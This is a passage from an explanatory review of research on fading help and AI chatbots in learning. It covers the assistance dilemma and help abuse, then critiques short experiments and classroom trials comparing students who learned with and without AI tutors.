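Short studies could also miss a benefit of fading. Expertise reversal predicts that fading improves learning once students know enough for the help to be redundant, and many students may not reach that point in a few lessons.

Belland notes that the analysis covers only cognitive outcomes and that fading might affect motivation or self-direction. *Academic self-efficacy, online self-efficacy, and fixed and faded scaffolding* (Triana-Vera and López-Vargas, 2025) reports that help students could fade themselves increased their confidence in their ability to learn technology content. The outcome was self-efficacy, so the result does not show that the students learned more.

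### The assistance dilemma and help abuse

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Cognitive Tutors, described the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving students information saves time and prevents errors, but they may take it in without much thought. Withholding it makes them produce the idea themselves, which helps them remember it, but they may get stuck or practise a mistake. Good experiments support both approaches. Koedinger and Aleven wanted a theory to predict the right balance for a given student and task, but did not think the field had one.

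Hou and colleagues report that reviews of the dilemma advise designers to keep a final hint available that gives the answer, so that a stuck student can move on. Tutoring programs commonly give a more detailed hint with each click of the hint button, ending with the solution.

Students often click straight through to the last hint, which gives the answer. Researchers call this help abuse. A student who needs the probability of drawing a red ball, 4/7, might get three hints: what is left in the bag, how many of those balls are red, and the fraction itself. The program scaffolds her work if she reads the first hint and thinks about it, but only gives her the answer if she clicks through all three in two seconds. Help abuse can also cause a program that fades help after correct answers to do so too early, unless it discounts correct answers that follow a hint.

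Ryan Baker and colleagues (2004) observed students using a Cognitive Tutor in mathematics lessons. Some clicked through the hints to reach the answer or guessed rapidly, which the researchers called "gaming the system". Gaming was associated with poor learning far more strongly than other off-task behaviour, including chatting to classmates. This is a correlation, and students who are already lost have more reason to game the program. Still, the study shows that a graded series of hints does not guarantee graded help, because students control the pace. An unrestricted chatbot can give them the answer on the first request.

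Letting students decide when to remove help has a similar weakness. Some programs have a button that students can press to remove support when they feel ready, but Belland points out that learners often struggle to make such decisions well.

### Performance in practice and lasting learning

A student's practice scores may fall when help fades, because she now makes mistakes that the help used to prevent. Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork reviewed decades of research in *Learning Versus Performance* (2015) and concluded that practice scores are a poor guide to learning. They define *performance* as what a person can do during practice and *learning* as the relatively permanent change that remains afterwards. Bjork calls conditions that make practice harder but improve learning *desirable difficulties*. They include spacing practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem and recalling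 material instead of rereading it.

Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised in blocks, one solid at a time, while the other got the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the blocked group solved 89% of the problems and the mixed group 60%. On a test a week later, the blocked group solved 20% and the mixed group 63%. The blocked order had been a hidden form of help, because students could tell from it which formula to use, and they didn't have that help on the test.

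Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt (1990) directly compared fading with permanent help as volunteers practised a precise arm movement. Some got feedback on their accuracy after every attempt, while others got it often at first and less often later. The second group remembered the movement better on a delayed test without feedback. The usual explanation is that people who always get feedback come to rely on it and stop judging the movement for themselves. But when Gabriele Wulf and colleagues (1998) taught people to use a ski simulator, more frequent feedback led to better learning, perhaps because the task was complex enough that learners needed guidance for longer.

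Studies that tested students straight after practice may therefore have missed a benefit of fading.

Difficulty is desirable only if the learner can eventually overcome it. Research on *productive failure*, in which students attempt a problem before learning the method, has found the same limit. Hou and colleagues note that the early attempt helps only if a later phase brings the students' attempts together and builds on them. A student who writes 5/8 × 5/8 and puzzles over it for ten minutes may learn more from a later explanation, but without one she may just remember the wrong answer.

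## Short experiments that take the AI away before the test

Several research teams have tested how one session with a chatbot affects what people can do without it. They randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, usually for less than an hour, then took the chatbot away and gave everyone the same test. People who practised problems with AI did worse on the test than people who practised alone, but those who used AI to study new material or learn to write mostly did better.

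### Practising fractions and reading questions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to three-step ones. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the last three problems were the test. The control group did all 15 alone. In both groups, people saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem.

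The AI group solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while it had the AI. On the test, it solved 57% of the problems and the control group solved 74%, a difference of −0.45 SD.

Some of this gap probably comes from a design flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. These totals include people who failed an attention check. So the control group lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began, while the AI group probably kept most of its own.

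For the second experiment, they recruited 667 new people and started everyone on three easy fraction problems without AI. They used only these problems and an attention check to decide whom to exclude, and this time they excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the test. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

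The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions in the style of the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each question presented two short texts and usually asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Effect (SD) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
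|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, flaw fixed | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and fixed the flaw. The 95% range for its effect is −0.36 to −0.03 SD, so AI probably lowered scores, but perhaps only slightly. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the AI group still did worse (78% versus 85%).

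It is less clear what these people lost. They had learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget how to add them. The control group, however, had just spent ten minutes practising, and one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem. In the second experiment, the instructions also encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper, so more of that group may have had a pen ready when the test began.

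To find out whether AI left people worse off than before, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third group that took the test without practising. If that group had also solved 71%, the AI users would only have missed the benefit of practice. Without such a group, the researchers can't tell impairment from missed practice, although they write of impaired performance.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues measure persistence, meaning continued work on a difficult task, by how often people skipped a test problem. They argue that skipping shows a lack of motivation rather than a lack of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But right answers earned nothing either. Everyone received the same few dollars for about 15 minutes, and skipping was the quickest way to finish. The skip rate therefore partly measures how much unpaid effort people were willing to make, and some of them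 surely skipped problems because they couldn't do them.

The evidence that AI reduced persistence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the exclusion flaw left more weak participants in the AI group, and weak participants probably skip more. In the second, the groups' skip rates differed by three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only the reading experiment, with 168 people, was a clean comparison that showed a clear difference. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip in that experiment, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

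Giving up doesn't explain all of the lower scores, even though the researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved. Based on the averages, the AI group in the second experiment solved about 79% of the problems it attempted, compared with 83% for the control group. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out that they could have solved it. Both reasons are conjectures, because the experiments didn't measure people's expectations or their beliefs about their own ability.

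A student taking an exam that counts towards her degree has a much stronger reason to keep trying than a study participant on Prolific. The finding may apply better to optional exercises, which she can abandon without immediate consequences.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most said they had mainly asked for answers.

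| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solved on test | Skipped on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did clearly worse. Because people chose which to ask for, this difference doesn't establish that taking answers does damage or that taking hints is harmless. Those who chose answers may have been less interested in the task from the start.

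In the table, the people who chose to ignore the chatbot solved 12 percentage points more of the test than the control group. Neither group used AI, so AI use can't explain the gap. People who turn down ready-made answers are probably keener or better at fractions, and those who asked for hints could differ in the same way, though less, from those who asked for answers. The groups scored similarly on three problems at the start, but these were too few and too easy to show small differences between people.

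The answer-seekers also scored 11 points lower on the test than on their own easy problems, while the control group's average barely changed. This comparison accounts for each person's starting level, but not for changes in motivation. Someone who got bored halfway through would start asking for answers and also do badly on the test.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, scored substantially worse on a later test without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant to explain the code it wrote did better than those who handed over the work or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors. The sample was small, and here too the developers chose how to use the AI.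 Still, the harm in this experiment is more relevant to students than adults' lower scores on fractions they learned long ago, because the developers were learning something new.

### Studying an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in their own experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. They assigned each student one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while the other could search the web and the library but not use AI.

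Everyone then took a five-question test without AI or notes. A week later they came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without AI. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests, and hardly any had looked up the topic in between. Each correct answer in either session earned a lottery ticket, and 30 tickets won $100.

On the immediate test, the control group got 56% of the questions right, and access to AI added 7 percentage points, or 0.28 SD. A week later, the control group scored 50% and the AI group's advantage was 4 points, or 0.21 SD. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so a lasting benefit is likely but not certain. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

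These figures compare students who were allowed to use AI with students who were not, but about 30% of those allowed to use it never did. The effect on those who did use it was therefore probably larger, and the researchers estimate it at 0.41 SD on the immediate test.

Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, by their own admission and by the proctors' observations. Leaving out everyone who admitted cheating lowers the immediate effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the result after a week is more reliable in this respect.

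Both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent a slightly smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Having a chatbot draft part of an essay may leave a student more time to learn about CRISPR. That would not work for the student with the bag of balls, because doing the exercise is the practice she needs.

Contractor and Reyes also used chat logs to group the AI users by how they had used it. Students who used AI to explain things scored 0.34 SD above the control group at first and 0.24 SD above it a week later. Students who had the AI do the work handed in first essays that graders rated 1.5 SD higher than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. Only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten students, had the AI do the work, so this comparison is not strong evidence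 for asking for explanations instead.

The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes placed 32% of AI users in the group that had the AI do the work. In their October revision, they placed 9% in that group and another 27% in a mixed group that asked for both explanations and text. The mixed group scored highest on the immediate test, so having a chatbot write part of an essay evidently doesn't stop students from learning about its subject. The revision also lowered the share of the immediate gain that lasted a week from 76% to 54%.

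### Making students read before they can ask

Making students wait is the simplest way to stop them from asking a chatbot too early. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second could also question an AI tutor from the start, and a third had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. All three then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

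Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that students who had to read before using the tutor would learn more than those who had it from the start. Instead, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than the text-only group, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which could be chance. The 0.21 SD difference between the two tutor groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so waiting may not have done any harm, but the data nearly rule out the benefit the researchers had expected.

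Students who had the tutor from the start still read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, and they asked more as the session went on. Students who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor appeared, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think these students' questions had piled up while they read, and that it is better to resolve confusion when it arises. This fits the recorded behaviour, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

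The result counts against withholding help for a fixed time, but not against fading, because the delayed group went from no help to full help, the reverse of what a scaffolding tutor does. The delay also didn't depend on how much help a student needed, so a student who was lost on the first page waited the same ten minutes as one who understood everything.

Two features of the experiment favoured the tutor. The students had no exercise or essay to hand over to it. The text-only group could do little except reread, because the researchers didn't let anyone take notes or highlight. Students who could make notes or test themselves might have narrowed the gap.

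Fischer and colleagues report that the tutor helped most among students who had done badly on an earlier test and those who procrastinated little. But of the five such traits they tested statistically, only one clearly changed the tutor's effect: students who thought it important not to be bored during the experiment benefited less than others did.

### Learning to write from an AI's example

People can also learn from a chatbot without asking for explanations. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people learned from finished text that an AI produced at the press of a button. The researchers taught 2,238 adults from Prolific five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them, another practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Afterwards, everyone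 rewrote a different letter without AI.

People who had practised with the AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD, though they had typed far less and reported less effort. A day later their advantage was similar, at 0.41 SD, and those who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised.

A second experiment tested whether the AI's letter was enough by itself. Some people looked at a letter that the AI had improved but did no editing. They spent less time than the other two groups, but later wrote letters as well as people who had practised with the tool and better than people who had practised alone. This resembles the older finding that novices who only study worked examples can do as well as those who also solve problems.

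In another experiment, with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI scored 0.20 SD higher than those who practised with personal feedback from professional editors. But GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the researchers had built the AI tool to apply, so people who used the tool had in effect seen a model answer for the marking scheme. When human judges chose which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview, the AI and editor groups did equally well. In the first experiment, human judges did prefer the letters of people who had practised with AI, but those letters won only 54% of comparisons, against 50% for the letters of people who had practised alone.

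So the improvement was real but probably smaller than the scores suggest. Lira and colleagues doubt that it would carry over to mathematics or programming. A reader who knows the principles of writing a good letter can see how the writer applied them, but the answer 5/14 doesn't show how to get it. A full worked solution is in between, because it shows the steps but not how the writer knew to take them.

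### A surprise test after 45 days

Of these experiments, the one in Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* had the longest delay before the test. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. He told half of them to use ChatGPT as they liked and the other half to use books, articles and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, he gave them a 20-question test without saying what it was for. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD with a 95% range from 0.24 to 1.12.

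Barcaui interprets this as faster forgetting, but he didn't test the students right after the presentations. In his graph of the two groups' forgetting, he assumes that both started at 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT students may have forgotten more, or learned less to begin with.

The second possibility is quite plausible, because the ChatGPT students spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing and the others 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. But the adjustment doesn't show how much of the harm came from shorter study, because the group students were assigned to affected how long they studied. Students who finished in three hours with ChatGPT therefore aren't comparable to those who chose to stop after three hours without it.

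Other weaknesses could have made the gap larger or smaller. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, although nearly equal numbers dropped out of each group. Nobody checked whether the other group avoided chatbots, and if some of those students used one, the true effect might be larger. The test also covered all the topics evenly, but each student had prepared a presentation on only one, so it is hard to tell how much the scores reflect what students remembered from their own preparation.

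Despite these faults, the experiment is the closest of the group to ordinary coursework. The students had a real assignment, worked where and when they liked, and could stop as soon as it was done. If a chatbot halves the time an assignment takes, students may learn less overall even if they learn as much per minute as they would without it.

### What people thought they had learned

Three of the teams also asked people how well they thought they had done, which gives some early evidence on calibration. After the learning session at Middlebury, students with and without AI rated their own knowledge about the same, although the AI group then scored higher. When Contractor and Reyes later asked how much AI had changed their scores, students who had been allowed to use it guessed a gain of 3 percentage points, close to the estimated 4. Students who had not been allowed to use it guessed that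 it would have added 25 points.

Fischer and colleagues found a small sign of overconfidence only among students who had to wait for the tutor. Both tutor groups' estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were about 0.2 SD higher than the text-only group's. The actual gain over the text-only group was larger than that for students who had the tutor throughout, but somewhat smaller, and possibly zero, for those who had to wait.

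Lira and colleagues found no inflated confidence. People who had practised with AI learned more than people who had practised alone, but they did not believe they had learned more. One short session doesn't seem to make people greatly overestimate their ability, though a term of copying tidy solutions still could.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

| Study | Task | Pay for right answers or good work on the test | Time of test | Effect of AI (SD) |
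|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions (second experiment) | No | At once | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reading questions | No | At once | −0.42 |
| Barcaui | Preparing a presentation | None reported | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | Yes | One week | +0.21 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook chapter | Yes | At once | +0.34 |
| Lira and colleagues | Cover letters | Yes | One day | +0.41 |

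(The figure for Fischer and colleagues is for students who had the tutor throughout.)

The quality of the AI probably doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found harm with GPT-5, which is more capable than the GPT-4 models used in the Berlin and Middlebury studies that found gains.

The delay before the test doesn't explain the difference in results either. The harm in the fraction and reading experiments appeared immediately, while the gains at Middlebury were still visible after a week. Contractor and Reyes found a smaller gain after a week than on the first day, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gain shrank. A gain might still turn into a loss over a month or two. Testing that would require an experiment with both an immediate test and a much later one, and Barcaui's did not have both.

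The evidence is mixed on another possible explanation, that AI helps people learn content but stops them from practising skills. The results for solving fractions and answering reading questions, which are skills, and for learning facts about CRISPR, which are content, fit this explanation. But people got better at writing cover letters, also a skill, with AI, and Barcaui's students did worse even though they were learning content. No experiment in the table assigned the same people to learn both skills and content with and without AI, so the explanation rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways.

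In every row of the table, AI helped where people were paid for doing well on the test and did harm where they apparently weren't. Payment gives students a reason to make sure they understand what the chatbot tells them and to keep trying once it is gone. But with only six results from five teams, this pattern could be a coincidence. The paid students at Middlebury and in Berlin also knew that they were preparing for a test, which may matter more than the money. An experimenter could settle this fairly cheaply by repeating the fraction experiment and paying a random half of the participants for correct answers, but none of these teams did so.

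Researchers have directly tested only one of these differences, whether people look for answers or explanations. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave people the same AI tool but steered a randomly chosen group towards using it for learning, for example through written advice, compulsory notes or a prompt that withheld answers. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of the six, including a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish schools. In another, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

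This can't fully account for the results, because Lira and colleagues' participants learned from finished letters without asking for explanations. Their result makes more sense if we consider what the AI replaced. People who practised cover letters on their own didn't measurably improve, so those who let the AI do the rewriting lost very little and gained a good example. Practising fractions probably improves performance, at least for the next few minutes, so people who copied the answers missed useful practice. The text-only students in Berlin could only reread seven pages for 25 minutes, which the tutor could also easily improve on.

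On this account, AI does harm when it replaces practice that works, and it helps most when a student's alternative is poor. This fits most of the results and agrees with older research on practice and worked examples. It is still largely conjecture, because measuring the benefit of practising alone requires a comparison group that did no practice, and only Lira and colleagues included one.

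## Trials in schools and university courses

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session. A course lasts months, with a teacher, classmates and marks that count, and students have time to form good or bad habits with a chatbot. Several research teams have therefore given AI to whole classes and compared their results with those of similar classes without it. Exam scores fell in a Turkish school where students could get answers on demand, and rose in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around an AI tutor.

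Trials of AI in schools and university courses are rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a November 2026 review by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, out of a collection that *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) puts at 1,686. The review's first edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) had found only 20, none of them about students in American schools. Much of that early research tested adults or lasted as little as 20 minutes. The newer papers include five on American school students, but Stanford warns against generalising from them to other American schools.

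Pooling the studies doesn't make up for the shortage of good ones. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 pooled analyses of AI in education. All showed a benefit, but the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed. The individual trials are more informative because they show what the students did with the AI and what the test measured.

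### Answers or hints in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes in grades nine to eleven to one of three groups. The school had already placed students in these classes at random, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation of the trial. The researchers left out honours classes, which the school had not filled at random.

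Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each one, the teacher first explained a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then practised, and the three groups differed only in this part:

- The control group had textbooks and class notes.
- The *GPT Base* group had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT.
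- The *GPT Tutor* group had the same chatbot with hidden instructions, written by teachers, to give step-by-step hints and keep back the answer. The instructions also included the correct solutions.

Finally, everyone took an exam on paper without laptops, books or notes. The exam problems tested the same concepts as the practice problems. Independent graders marked both sets, and both counted towards students' grades.

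| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (unrestricted chatbot) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (guarded tutor) | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. For example, if the control group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The practice figures also show how hard the problems were. A score 127% higher is 2.27 times as high, and no group can average more than 100%, so the control group can't have averaged more than about 44%.

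Most students with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer. It was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets. They may have done badly in the exam because they skipped the practice, learned wrong methods, or both. The trial can't separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions.

Wrong answers probably don't fully explain why students did worse after using AI. In the online fraction experiments, the chatbot had the right solution to every problem, but people who had used it did somewhat worse afterwards. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students today would pick up fewer errors but have even more reason to copy.

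The guarded tutor avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the control group, who had worked from a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have considered it a great success. The tutor's users also went straight from hints to no help, much like the abrupt change that Renkl and his colleagues had tried to smooth out in worked examples. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that their instructions to the tutor were fairly simple. More advanced tutors might do better.

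Students in both AI groups misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

The trial shows students learning less from about an hour of practice, not losing a skill they already had. The exam came at the end of each session, so it is also unclear how long the gap lasted. Still, the trial is among the most direct evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can harm learning in a real classroom.

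### Allowing AI in one of two economics classes

UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports a small comparison that found no such harm over a whole semester. Christian Rojas taught the same antitrust economics course to two classes, one straight after the other. He encouraged the 29 students in one class to use tools such as ChatGPT, gave them guidance and required them to disclose their use. He didn't let the 28 students in the other class use AI, but gave them equivalent study support.

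Both classes took exams on paper, without notes or AI, and Rojas and his colleagues found no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. But with so few students, the 95% margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so they could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit. Students were not randomly assigned to the classes. Rojas allowed AI in the afternoon class because afternoon classes had historically done slightly worse, a choice that made a result favoring AI less likely.

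In Rojas's study, the class with AI was more satisfied with the course and spent less time on homework and exam preparation. Rojas cautions that many of the outcomes other than marks were self-reported, but if these results are accurate, AI saved the students time without obviously lowering their marks. Barcaui's business students also saved time with ChatGPT but did worse on a surprise test weeks later. Rojas's students had guidance and knew an exam was coming, which may explain the difference.

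### A course assistant that few students opened

The University of Maryland ran a much larger trial in autumn 2025, before deciding whether to offer its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects across the university. Jing Liu, who led the trial, is not the same Liu as in the fraction experiments. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the assistant to their course websites. Fifteen instructors got the assistant and 15 did not, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

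The assistant was based on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two were using that mode at the end of term. In most courses it therefore answered directly, like an ordinary chatbot. Students could choose whether and when to use it.

The researchers compared classes taking the same course and found large declines in those with access:

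| Outcome | Effect of access (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Views of course web pages | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

Participation included discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. Page views could fall harmlessly if students asked the assistant about deadlines instead of looking them up, but that wouldn't explain fewer quizzes. In classes with access, students who used the assistant were also more likely than those who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students first in their families to attend university.

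Across all the courses, including those matched only with a similar course, grades fell by 0.29 SD, a result that misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A revised version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, added this weaker result to its summary.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant could have caused such declines. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use. Bartanen concludes that the results "lack face validity", meaning that they seem implausible.

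A rough calculation supports this objection. If the drop in grades came entirely from the students who used the assistant, and 15% of students used it in these classes too, the average effect on each user would be:

−0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A drop that large would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, and a few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to cause that.

The assistant may have affected students who never opened it, for example if instructors changed their teaching because it was available. The declines could also reflect differences between instructors. The trial had thousands of students, but the researchers randomly assigned only 30 instructors, so a few who marked strictly or put little of their course online could have shifted the averages.

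Even without these problems, the trial would provide little evidence about unaided performance. Final grades usually combine several kinds of work, and the researchers did not give every course a common test without AI. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) points out that students in both groups could also use other chatbots. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding an official assistant, not the effect of having AI at all. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study", and has postponed the wider launch.

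Jing Liu and colleagues examined records of what students asked the assistant. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students mostly used the assistant as a reference source, although it could have given them exercises or commented on their attempts.

### Two years with a tutor in remedial mathematics

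Low use was also the main finding of a much longer trial in American schools, although this time students could use the AI during compulsory lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes scheduled every day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in those sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software.

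Khanmigo is a tutor that gives hints and asks questions but doesn't supply answers. The researchers measured learning with a mathematics test that the district gives all students each term, independently of Khan Academy. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student up two or three percentiles.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure from the same paper, an estimated gain of 0.14 SD for students who took part actively for a full year. It is reasonable to look at this group, because many students in the main estimate had caught up and left the remedial sessions. But both figures are for the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy practice without AI appears to produce similar gains. The test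 results therefore provide no evidence that Khanmigo added anything.

Students used Khanmigo too little to have learned much from it. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student sent none on two-thirds of practice days and sent messages in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

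In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open by itself soon after an exercise loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". These students had fallen behind, so their reluctance to ask for help fits Wood's observations of children. The Maryland results fit less well, because students with the weakest school grades were generally more likely than others to try the assistant.

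Younger children behaved similarly. Stanford's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two randomized trials with about 350 elementary school pupils. Their schools set aside time for at least two half-hour sessions a week with an AI reading tutor, but the pupils used it very little.

Teachers may be able to change this by assigning the work. Goblins is an AI mathematics tutor for which teachers choose the problems. In Arizona, about half of 6,000 middle school students solved at least two problems a week with it. Barshay reports that these students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. Jing Liu, who also led this study, did not randomly assign students to use Goblins, so keener students may have both solved more problems and scored higher.

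### Lessons built around an AI tutor

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers decided when students would use AI and what they would ask it about. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students could use only its Guided Learning feature, which is meant to lead them to an answer with questions.

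In a typical lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles the next lesson. The teacher wrote the opening prompts in advance and walked around the room to help pairs who were stuck.

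After the trial, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a mathematics test, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% range is 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the benefit could range from negligible to substantial. Half the questions covered material from the trial period and the rest covered broader mathematics. Teachers were told to use Gemini only in the chosen lessons, so students should not have had it during the test.

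Google has an interest in a good result, but the researchers published their analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to write, give and score the tests. The company scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The evidence about the conversations is less independent because another Gemini model classified the messages. It classified 76% of Gemini's messages as asking guiding questions and 2% as giving direct solutions.

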